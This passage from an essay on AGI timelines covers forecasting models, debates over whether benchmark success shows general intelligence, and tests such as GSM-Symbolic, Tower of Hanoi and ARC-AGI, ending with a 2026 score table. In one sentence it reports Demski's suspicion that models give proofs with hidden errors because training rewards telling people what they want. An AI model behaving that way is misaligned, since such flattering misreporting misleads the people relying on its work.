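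Demski objects that the same reasoning would show bridges to be a long way off, since piles of steel don't turn into bridges by chance, yet people who set out to build bridges succeed. Benson-Tilsen accepts that effort makes success much more likely and sooner. But he says that to predict success within a few years, a forecaster also needs to know roughly what the first bridge requires, and would want to have seen a proof of concept for its core elements. He seems right about what a narrow forecast needs, but it's less clear that 30% is a narrow forecast, since it leaves 70% for later dates.

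### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In the model's terms, Erdil and Kokotajlo's November 2026 debate is about how fast ideas arrive, and hardly about *w*.

Erdil told Patel that the main difference was over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AIs use them more efficiently to make still better AIs. This continues long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, thinks the evidence for this scenario is too weak for high confidence and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects limitations such as data inefficiency to disappear fairly quickly after that.

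Kokotajlo can therefore concede that today's systems lack important abilities. If AI research makes ten years of progress in six months, an idea the field would have found in a decade takes half a year, and three such ideas take eighteen months on average. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 and the AI Futures Project's November forecast depend on the same kind of acceleration. If research does accelerate this much, the long branch becomes short and the value of *w* matters little.

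In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled a November 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra in which his timeline was about three times as long as Cotra's, and hers about three times as long as Kokotajlo's. People whose timelines differ by such a ratio can expect the same sequence of events and disagree only about how long each one will take. That is a milder disagreement than the one between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, who disagree about what has to happen.

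### Why some forecasts fall off after 2030

Demski expects the chance per year to fall sharply if his target hasn't arrived by 2030. A steady rate of ideas would instead produce a smooth forecast, with nothing special about 2030. Benson-Tilsen found the drop strange, and asked why Demski's forecast didn't resemble drawing from an urn with the same 10% chance every year.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* discusses an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, but developers have been increasing the amount they use about four times as fast as they did for most of the history of AI. Because they are moving through the possible requirements unusually quickly, each of these years has a higher chance than usual of being the one in which they reach the required amount.

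The argument also works in reverse when growth slows. Demski relied on Vladimir Nesov's analysis, which found that the raw computing power of a leading training system was growing about 160-fold every four years, or 3.55-fold a year. In 2025, Demski thought that this could not continue past 2030 unless something quite extreme happened, and that it might falter from 2028. By then, another tenfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, need too much electricity and take too long to build.

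Computing power that grows 3.55-fold a year increases about 560-fold in five years. If growth then slowed to 1.4-fold a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the next 560-fold increase would take almost nineteen years.

Five years without AGI would also be evidence about *w*. The chance of seeing no AGI in that time was 30% if current methods suffice and 98.6% if they don't. For the person who started at 0.8, Bayes' rule gives a new *w* of 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.986), or about 0.55. This person's forecast for the next five years falls to 41%, from 56% for the first five, even if investment keeps growing as before. If growth in computing power drops to 1.4-fold a year and the short branch depends on nothing else, the forecast is 18%. The person who started at 0.05 drops to less than 0.02, a small change because this person already expected no AGI by then.

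Benson-Tilsen objects that Shulman's argument is valid only if developers are scaling up every input that AGI needs, including original thought about the nature of intelligence. The number of people doing this thinking has grown much less than the number of chips. Many new researchers are working on variations of the same ideas, and extra people can barely speed up discoveries that have to come one after another. Benson-Tilsen also asked Demski why failure by 2030 should suggest a wait of decades. The field might turn out to need a small, medium or large adjustment, which would spread the probability of AGI over many years.

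Demski replied that the abruptness comes from money, talent and other resources running short, while his confidence in the methods would change gradually. This reasonably explains why his curve bends, but it is in slight tension with his view that scaling alone has at most a 10% chance of success by 2030. The slowdown can explain most of the drop only if investment also pays for shifts in technique, through researchers' salaries and computing power for experiments. It probably does, at least for ordinary ideas.

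### How a median can move by decades

Demski reported in the same exchange that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after he talked with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen or the researcher Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau.

A fairly small change in *w* can produce what sounds like a complete change of mind. Suppose the long branch needs five ideas at one per decade, which gives it a median of 47 years. The overall median is then about 10 years for a person who puts *w* at 0.55 and 24 years for one who puts it at 0.45. Lowering *w* from 0.6 to 0.4 moves the median from 7 years to 29.

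The reason is a flat stretch in the middle of the forecast. Fifteen years out, the short branch has contributed nearly all of its probability and the long branch about 2% of its own, so the total is close to *w* and rises slowly for some time. The curve crosses 50% before it flattens if *w* is above one half, but if *w* is below one half, it crosses only many years later, when the long branch contributes more.

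The probability of AGI within five years is much more stable than the median. When *w* falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the probability drops from 39% to 32%, while the median shifts by fourteen years. Two people at these values would make similar plans for the next few years, but someone who saw only their medians might assign them to opposite camps. The median is therefore one of the worst single numbers to quote for a two-branch forecast.

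The size of the jump in the median depends on how far apart the branches are. If the long branch requires three ideas that arrive at a rate of one per decade, lowering the short branch's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 moves the median only from 7 years to 15, because the long branch starts adding probability before the short branch has finished.

### Survey medians

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. With *A* and *B* from the worked example and *w* set to 0.15, the two-branch model nearly matches both points, reaching 10% after four years (2027) and 50% after about 23 (2046).

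The survey doesn't establish that the typical researcher gives current methods a 15% chance, because many different curves pass through any two points. The survey curve also combines many people's answers, and it would look the same if 15% of researchers were sure of the short branch and 85% were sure of the long one.

The curve also depends on the analysts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents supply only three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. The analysts fit a continuous distribution to each person's three points and then combine the distributions, and both steps involve judgement. Sarma and colleagues add that reframing a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. But they don't think wording and definitions explain every difference between forecasts,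 since people with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

The next survey in the series polled more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems the same month the survey results came out.

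The 2054 figure is odd even without hindsight. Machines that outperform humans at every task must outperform them at open problems in mathematics, so the mathematical milestone should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the 2024 survey's median for the mathematical milestone was 2054, seven years later than the 2023 survey's median for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers might have become more pessimistic between the surveys, but between 2022 and 2023 their forecast had moved thirteen years earlier. More likely, people answer each question by intuition and don't derive their answers from a common picture of how AI will develop.

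### Betting odds

Benson-Tilsen says much the same about his own numbers, which he offered reluctantly. He thinks a single probability combines things he has thought through with things he knows nothing about. For example, the date of AGI depends on how many people will be doing original research towards it in fifteen years. He has no idea how many will be, and considers this largely a social question. He also worries that published probabilities hide the reasoning behind them, which is the useful part, and that people copy one another's numbers until they form a consensus nobody has checked.

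The two-branch model is open to the same criticism. No one has measured *w*, and no one can count the missing ideas before finding them. Even then the count is partly subjective, since training on human preferences could be one idea or half a dozen. The steady rate assumes that the research community stays the same size, which is why Benson-Tilsen would have stretched his curve to allow for changes in the number of original researchers. A forecast of 56% from this model therefore states the odds at which someone would bet, and its apparent precision comes from the arithmetic.

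Odds can still be good enough to act on. Benson-Tilsen, for example, says that a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 would imply practical decisions he considers mistaken, and that even 10% probably would. He wants to know how to divide effort between projects that help if AGI comes within ten years and projects that need twenty or fifty years. For that choice, the difference between 5% and 56% matters far more than the difference between 56% and 58%. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than optimise around a single date.

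Benson-Tilsen adds that even a correct consensus can lead to a bad division of effort. If every funder thinks AGI will probably come within ten years, and each funds only the few projects at the top of the same list, a project that would take thirty years to produce results gets no money, even if they all think there is a fair chance it will be needed.

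## Whether impressive performance shows general ability

Any estimate of *w*, the probability that current methods suffice, depends heavily on what a model's successes reveal about it. When an LLM passes a law exam or explains a difficult theorem, people tend to credit it with the general ability that a person would need to do the same. The argument goes like this:

1. In people, doing task X well indicates a general ability G.
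2. The model does X well.
3. Therefore the model has G.

One argument that models have general ability rests on two premises: impressive performance indicates general ability in people, and models perform impressively. The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because the first is only about people. The argument also needs the assumption that impressive performance indicates general ability in models, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

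### Why the inference works for people

Examiners can't check every possible use of a concept, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

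They treat an understanding of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct function is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of functions that people actually have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore has the concept. Models have their own set of functions, *F*ₗ. If one of these matches *f*\* on the keystone questions but differs elsewhere, a model can pass the exam without having the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. The paper shows that human exams are valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. The exams would also be valid if *F*ₗ were only contained in *F*ₕ, so someone defending the inference from exam success to understanding needs to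 show only that models never misunderstand in ways that people don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that a model could define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example, and they misclassified about 28% of the examples they were shown. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

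Those failure rates are too old to describe current models. Giving a correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding in people, since plenty of students can recite a definition they can't use. Demski compared the LLMs he knew in 2025 to students who had memorised the textbook and skipped the exercises. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell describes a similar student, who has memorised a problem and its solution but can't do a slightly different version. Psychologists call this performance without competence. Good examiners set unfamiliar problems because people can also sometimes perform well without being competent.

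### The broken inference

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that inferring ability from performance is a "broken inference" for LLMs. For example, he says that when a person says certain things about category theory, a listener can safely infer that the person has an "intuitive physics" of the mathematical objects. The person could recognise the same structure in a new setting, or add a property to an object and have some sense of which facts would still hold. Benson-Tilsen thinks an LLM can produce the same sentences without being able to do these things.

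Benson-Tilsen argues that developers optimise LLMs for tasks that are short, clearly scorable and rich in examples of good performance. People will never read a million passages of category theory, so the easiest way for them to talk sensibly about the subject is to learn it. There may be an easier way for a model trained on vast amounts of text. He thinks the best signs of real understanding are mostly in work that takes a long time, is hard to score and has few examples to learn from. Such work is also harder to talk about, so people are less likely to notice its absence.

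He also suspects that familiarity distorts people's impressions. He finds image generators about as impressive as LLMs, but he thinks LLMs look more intelligent to people because they were already used to computers making intricate pictures, but not intricate prose.

A control experiment can sometimes show that a model is relying on a shortcut. Mitchell describes an AI system that seemed good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers withheld the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, because their wording was somehow associated with the right answers.

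Benson-Tilsen's reason explains how the inference could fail, but does not establish that it fails in a particular case. Sometimes acquiring the ability is the easiest way for a model to produce the right answers. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied was also trained on a short, scorable task with thousands of examples, and it learned to add by rotating around circles, a method that worked on pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

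Failure doesn't always show a lack of ability either. Mitchell notes that a student may understand the material but freeze in the exam, which is competence without performance. Demski suspected something similar in LLMs. When he asked them to prove new theorems, their proofs usually contained a hidden error, often that of assuming the conclusion. He thought the models had a good grasp of what made a step valid, and blamed training that rewards them for giving people what they ask for. Later models' success with research-level proofs fits his explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that models got better at mathematics.

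### The missing update

When an AI does something impressive, observers conclude that it is more general than they thought. Benson-Tilsen accepts that conclusion but says they should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update.

Under Bayes' rule, a success is weaker evidence of general ability the more likely a pattern-based system is to succeed too. Suppose a system is either general or pattern-based, and an observer starts at even odds. The observer thinks a general system would do X with probability 0.9 and a pattern-based one with probability 0.1. If the system does X, the odds that it is general rise to 9 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), a probability of 90%. If the observer then learns that a pattern-based system would do X with probability 0.6, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), a probability of 60%.

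In the earlier five-year example, AGI had a 70% chance of arriving if current methods suffice and a 1.4% chance if three ideas are missing. Weighting the first chance by *w*, the probability that the system is general, and the second by 1 − *w* gives a forecast of 63% without the missing update and 43% with it. For an observer who started with *w* at 5%, X raises *w* to 32% without the missing update, which gives a forecast of 23%, and to 7% with it, which gives a forecast of 6%.

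The missing update weakens the first conclusion but doesn't reverse it. X still counts in favour of generality, because 60% is more than 50%. This holds as long as general systems are more likely than pattern-based ones to do X.

Lowering the probability that the system is general to 60% also requires evidence beyond the success itself. Suppose the observer was initially unsure how easy the task was for a pattern-based system, and assigned a 1-in-11 chance that such a system would produce X with probability 0.6 and a 10-in-11 chance that it would do so with probability 0.05. These average to 0.1, so seeing X still makes the system 90% likely to be general. The chance that X is easy for patterns rises only from 9% to 14%. The observer could get more evidence by examining how the system works or by finding things it can't do. For example, failures that are six times as likely in a pattern-based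 system as in a general one would lower the odds that the system is general from 9:1 to 1.5:1, which is 60%.

Demski makes a similar point in his exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, saying that to be properly surprised by LLMs, one has to get interested in what they can't do. He agrees with something like the missing update, partly because of his own record. In 2016 he privately gave a 50% chance that deep learning was the right approach for AGI, and he expected any such AGI to work with language first. When fluent LLMs arrived, he was surprised and confused, and he concluded that his real probability had been much lower than 50%.

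### Chess and the Turing test

Chess is a clear example of a task that turned out to need less general intelligence than people thought. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls Douglas Hofstadter's prediction in the 1979 book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Hofstadter thought such a program might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry instead.

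IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but all it could do was produce excellent moves. It could not discuss poetry or even answer basic questions about chess. Davis, who wrote after Kasparov had won their first match, points out that it could not answer what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis credited Kasparov's win to his ability to step outside the game and work out where the program was weak, but expected that a later program might win anyway. People relied heavily on abstraction to play great chess, but a machine could play it without that ability.

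Engineers designed Deep Blue to search through enormous numbers of chess moves and knew that it did nothing else, so nobody had to guess from its play whether it had general ability. The evidence about how LLMs do most tasks is much weaker.

The second case is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to check whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They chose Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time.

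GPT-4.5's result shows that the test doesn't require general intelligence only if GPT-4.5 lacked it, which is the question in dispute. The lower scores are more helpful. Participants chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's words back into questions, as the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which could write working software, 21% of the time. A test that can't separate those two measures how human a system seems over five minutes. A long conversation with expert judges would be a better measure of ability.

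Mitchell asks whether AI's recent success in mathematics, like Deep Blue's in chess, will mean little for other fields. Deep Blue could only play chess, but many of the advances in mathematics, as Nature notes, have come from systems based on general-purpose LLMs with no special mathematical training. The best reason to doubt the comparison is that the same kind of model that proves theorems also writes legal memos and debugs code.

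### Breadth

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in a 2026 *Nature* comment that LLMs are already AGI. According to Johnson, who wrote about their argument for the University of California, the four judge models as people judge one another, by increasingly demanding evidence. The first tier is ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any human would qualify. They say leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

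Many successes can be far stronger evidence of general ability than one. Suppose a pattern-based system has a 0.6 probability of succeeding at each of ten tasks, and a generally able system has a 0.9 probability. If the successes are independent, each one multiplies the odds of general ability by 1.5, and ten of them raise its probability from 50% to 98%. But if a single cause makes a pattern-based system succeed at all ten tasks, the successes after the first add no evidence, and the probability stays at 60%. Benson-Tilsen names a plausible common cause, which is that all ten tasks may be short, scorable and rich in examples.

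AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single number for each model predicts its scores well across 39 benchmarks. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people's test scores, and many attribute it to general intelligence.

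The correlations show that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, but they don't show why. A bigger encyclopaedia is better on both botany and military history without having any general ability, and models trained with more computing power and data could likewise improve at everything without gaining one. The correlations do make it unlikely that developers have built a separate trick for each test, but they don't show whether the models use general reasoning or a large and well-organised stock of learned solutions.

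Benson-Tilsen pictures two regions, one for what humans have written down and one for what LLMs can do. As the second grows to fill the first, LLMs succeed at more tasks, which he would expect of a system that draws on human text. He doesn't count this growth as further evidence that LLMs can go beyond the text, because early LLMs had already ruled out every theory that didn't predict it, though he wasn't sure of this reasoning. Demski drew the LLM region extending slightly outside the human one. He had found that LLMs could sometimes do small pieces of work that would have taken him some ingenuity.

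Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the psychologist's version of the objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen's group. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. Few people would credit the pigeons with flexible reasoning. In a more recent comparison, LLMs and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while LLMs gave confident answers.

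Chen's group doesn't think general intelligence has to work the way human intelligence does, so a difference in process isn't decisive by itself. It matters if it leads to different behaviour in some cases, as it did with the thinly evidenced sources. Leon Bergen, a member of the group, also says that LLMs learned about the world through processes unlike human learning and that nobody has a detailed account of how their abilities emerged. This complicates judging models the way people judge one another. People can infer a lot from a short conversation with a stranger because the stranger learned in much the same way they did.

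### Gaps and small steps

Demski made his "god of the gaps" charge about the hidden-cities experiment, but it applies to the critics' argument in general. The phrase comes from theology, where it describes a God whose role shrinks to whatever science has not yet explained. A critic who decides which ability is fundamental only after seeing what AI can do could keep making the argument however much AI improves.

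When Demski looks at the remaining failures, he tends to think of fixes that build on LLMs. His version of the missing update therefore leads to a different conclusion. He was surprised by how much AI progress came from scaling, and became more sceptical that further progress needs deep, once-in-a-century insights. If fluent conversation needed fewer such insights than people expected, the rest of intelligence might too.

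A forecaster who learns that simple methods can solve a task once considered profound should raise the probability that they can solve others. This evidence lowers the estimate of how general today's systems are, which lengthens timelines, but it can also lower the estimate of how much AGI requires, which shortens them. Which effect is larger depends on whether the remaining tasks resemble those already solved.

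Benson-Tilsen thinks impressive performance doesn't show general ability. He compares Demski's reasoning to watching the number of horses on a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and predicting a carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but this took several new technologies and meant abandoning horses. Demski agreed with the broad point but rejected its application to AI, where he thinks the choice of method has mattered less than how well people carry it out. He claims that genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection, do about as well as deep learning when they get similar amounts of ingenuity and computing power. If that is right, the need for new methods is less of a barrier in AI than it was for vehicles.

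### Who moved the goalposts

Demski feels that people keep moving the goalposts for the word "AGI", though he grants that this is sometimes necessary. He uses the term for the LLMs of 2025 because they are so much more general than chess engines and route planners. He reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that can do almost anything better than people can. Benson-Tilsen called this usage "very very stupid", since half of their argument was about whether current systems are generally intelligent at all. He suggested "LP25" instead, for "learning programs in 2025".

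Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They say that others later weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work, partly for commercial reasons. Chen's group says that commercial interests have instead made the standard too high, because companies want perfect reliability and instant learning, which no individual human offers.

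Both sides have a case, because different people dropped different tests of intelligence. Someone who treated championship chess as proof of general intelligence in 1979 was right to stop doing so after Deep Blue, because the program's design showed how little general intelligence the game required. ELIZA's score is a similar reason to distrust five-minute Turing tests. In both cases, there was other evidence against the test besides a machine passing it. A critic who drops a test only because a machine passed it has no such evidence and is assuming that machines lack the ability.

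### What a critic has to commit to

Demski asked Benson-Tilsen what concrete predictions followed from his view, and whether someone could build a benchmark of analogies to test it. Benson-Tilsen found the question annoying when people use it to avoid thinking about an idea that is still hard to state. He said people rely all the time on judgements they couldn't turn into a well-defined bet. He also doubts that benchmarks can test what matters, because a practical benchmark needs short tasks with clear scores, and he expects LLMs to look better than they are on such tasks.

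These are good reasons for him to keep his view, but they give other people little reason to adopt it, because a claim that no result could count against gives nobody a reason to change *w*. To make the objection testable, a critic needs to specify in advance the task, the deadline, the judge, how much help or prior demonstration is allowed, and how likely a pattern-based system is to succeed.

Suppose the critic gives a 5% chance of success at some task within three years, and everyone agrees that a general system would have a 50% chance. Success would then multiply the odds of generality by ten, raising the critic's *w* from 5% to 34%. Failure would lower the critic's *w* only to 2.7%, and an optimist's from 80% to 68%. With these numbers, success would be much more informative than failure, so an optimist who wants to be open to refutation needs to name tasks that a general system would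 almost certainly manage.

After a success, the critic may say that the task must have been easier than it looked. This is the missing update again, and it is legitimate if the critic has new evidence, such as a worked solution in the training data or a control experiment like the one with the diagrams. Without such evidence, the critic is raising the 5% after seeing the result.

Benson-Tilsen predicted, among other things, that within a few years LLMs probably wouldn't invent on their own many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. This prediction concerns the ability he thinks is missing, and mathematicians can judge it without a benchmark, though they may disagree about what is interesting. Demski committed himself more loosely, writing that a lack of "crazy stuff" by about 2029 would be at least some evidence against deep learning.

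## Tests built to tell the two apart

Researchers have designed several tests on which a system that reuses learned patterns should do worse than one that reasons. They change the details of a familiar problem, ask for the same thing repeatedly, make a simple puzzle longer, or set puzzles unlike any the system has seen. Like the sum 44,446 + 55,555, each test uses a case where the shortcut and the real method give different answers. Language models did badly on several of these tests in 2024 and 2025, and critics took the failures as evidence that AGI was far off. Scores on the best known of them have since risen considerably.

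### Familiar problems with new details

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school-level math word problems. The problems and their answers are online, so a model might score well because they were in its training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the problems into templates whose names and numbers could change, and generated 50 versions of each. Changing the numbers should lower the score of a model that has memorized the original answers, but it makes little difference to someone who understands the problem.

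Accuracy fell when the numbers changed, though the best models lost very little. A score near 95% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small drop could be due to chance. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and the extra clause mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The worst-hit model lost about 65 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, lost 17.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

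The models may have misread the question. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might also suppose that the small kiwis weren't meant to count. Testing people on the same questions would help to distinguish a misreading from an inability to reason.

GSM-Symbolic is now a poor test of current models because its questions have been public for two years. Newer models may have trained on the altered problems as well as the originals, so a high score in 2026 would prove little. The design is still useful with new questions.

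A recent test of that kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, which the researchers built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average for the top five fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

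Either brittle patterns or random slips could explain the drop to 86%. A model that errs on 3% of attempts, independently each time, gets five in a row right 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. One could tell the explanations apart by looking at where the errors fall. If a model always answers the original correctly and always gets one particular rewording wrong, it is relying on something in the original wording. If its errors are scattered, it probably has a sound method that it sometimes carries out badly.

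Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those errors than with text. A model that misreads a picture may still reason well about what it thinks is there. These errors matter for AGI because many jobs involve looking at things, but most of them are weak evidence of whether models reason or match patterns.

The choice of questions also affects the error rate. Models will get questions based on known failures wrong more often than easy questions picked at random. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports a similar choice. The last step in selecting its items serves only to keep the test challenging for the models it evaluates. During its pilot, many apparent failures of perception turned out to come from badly specified questions.

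### A longer puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten, but the same short rule works for any number of disks. A model that has grasped the rule should be able to solve larger puzzles, while a model that recalls worked examples should manage only the small ones that people usually write about.

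In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles of varying difficulty to compare models that write out long reasoning with close relatives that don't, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy versions, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models failed by about ten disks, and they failed at roughly the same size when the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well short of their token limit.

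*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published within days, argues that the real issue is "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment objects that the test required models to print every move, so a model that saw it would run out of space and stopped early got a zero. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution, yet the researchers had scored models as failing them. When Lawsen and Claude instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

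The objection about impossible puzzles is right. The objection about space is only partly right, because the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi take about 10,000 tokens, at about ten tokens each, and the Apple researchers allowed 64,000. The program doesn't show much either, since the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks and a model could retrieve it.

A better explanation for much of the collapse is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle without an error with probability

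*p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

With *p* at 99.9%, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. The success rate falls steeply even though the model is just as accurate on each move. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

Later re-runs gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that they wouldn't run out of room for the answer. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of people when a solution existed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues completed all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk tower without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh run of a small model and had several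 runs vote. They also supplied the strategy, so the result demonstrates reliable execution but offers little evidence about insight. Still, a weakness that fresh runs and voting can remove is unlikely to be a fundamental limit on reasoning.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet sees intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so he designed the ARC-AGI tests to prevent preparation altogether. Each puzzle in the first two versions has its own rule. The test-taker sees usually three pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to continue a line until it hits something. The puzzles assume only what most children know by about four, such as that objects persist and can be counted (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

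ARC-AGI-1 was released in 2019, and two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs became much larger over the next four years but still did poorly. Scores jumped in late 2024 with models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on one set of hidden puzzles, at very high cost.

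ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for, and people need about five minutes for each instead of thirty seconds. Every puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary people. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, notes that no AI system had scored above 5% in early 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% that December. In the contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware, the 2025 winner scored 24%. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation behind the tests released on 4 December.

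### Games without instructions

The third version, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has a handful of possible actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has to work out both by experimenting, and complete a series of levels that build on one another.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores players by how few actions they need. If *h* is a human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took, then

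*level score* = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and official runs stop at five times the human count. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the easy first one contributes only a fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Current models of the time were mostly failing at the tutorial.

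The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game if at least two finished it. The human score of 100% therefore means that every game is within some people's reach, not that a typical person would score 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

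Scores stayed below 1% through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* puts those two models at 0.43% and 0.18%. Then they rose quickly:

| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard setup | With its reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
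| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

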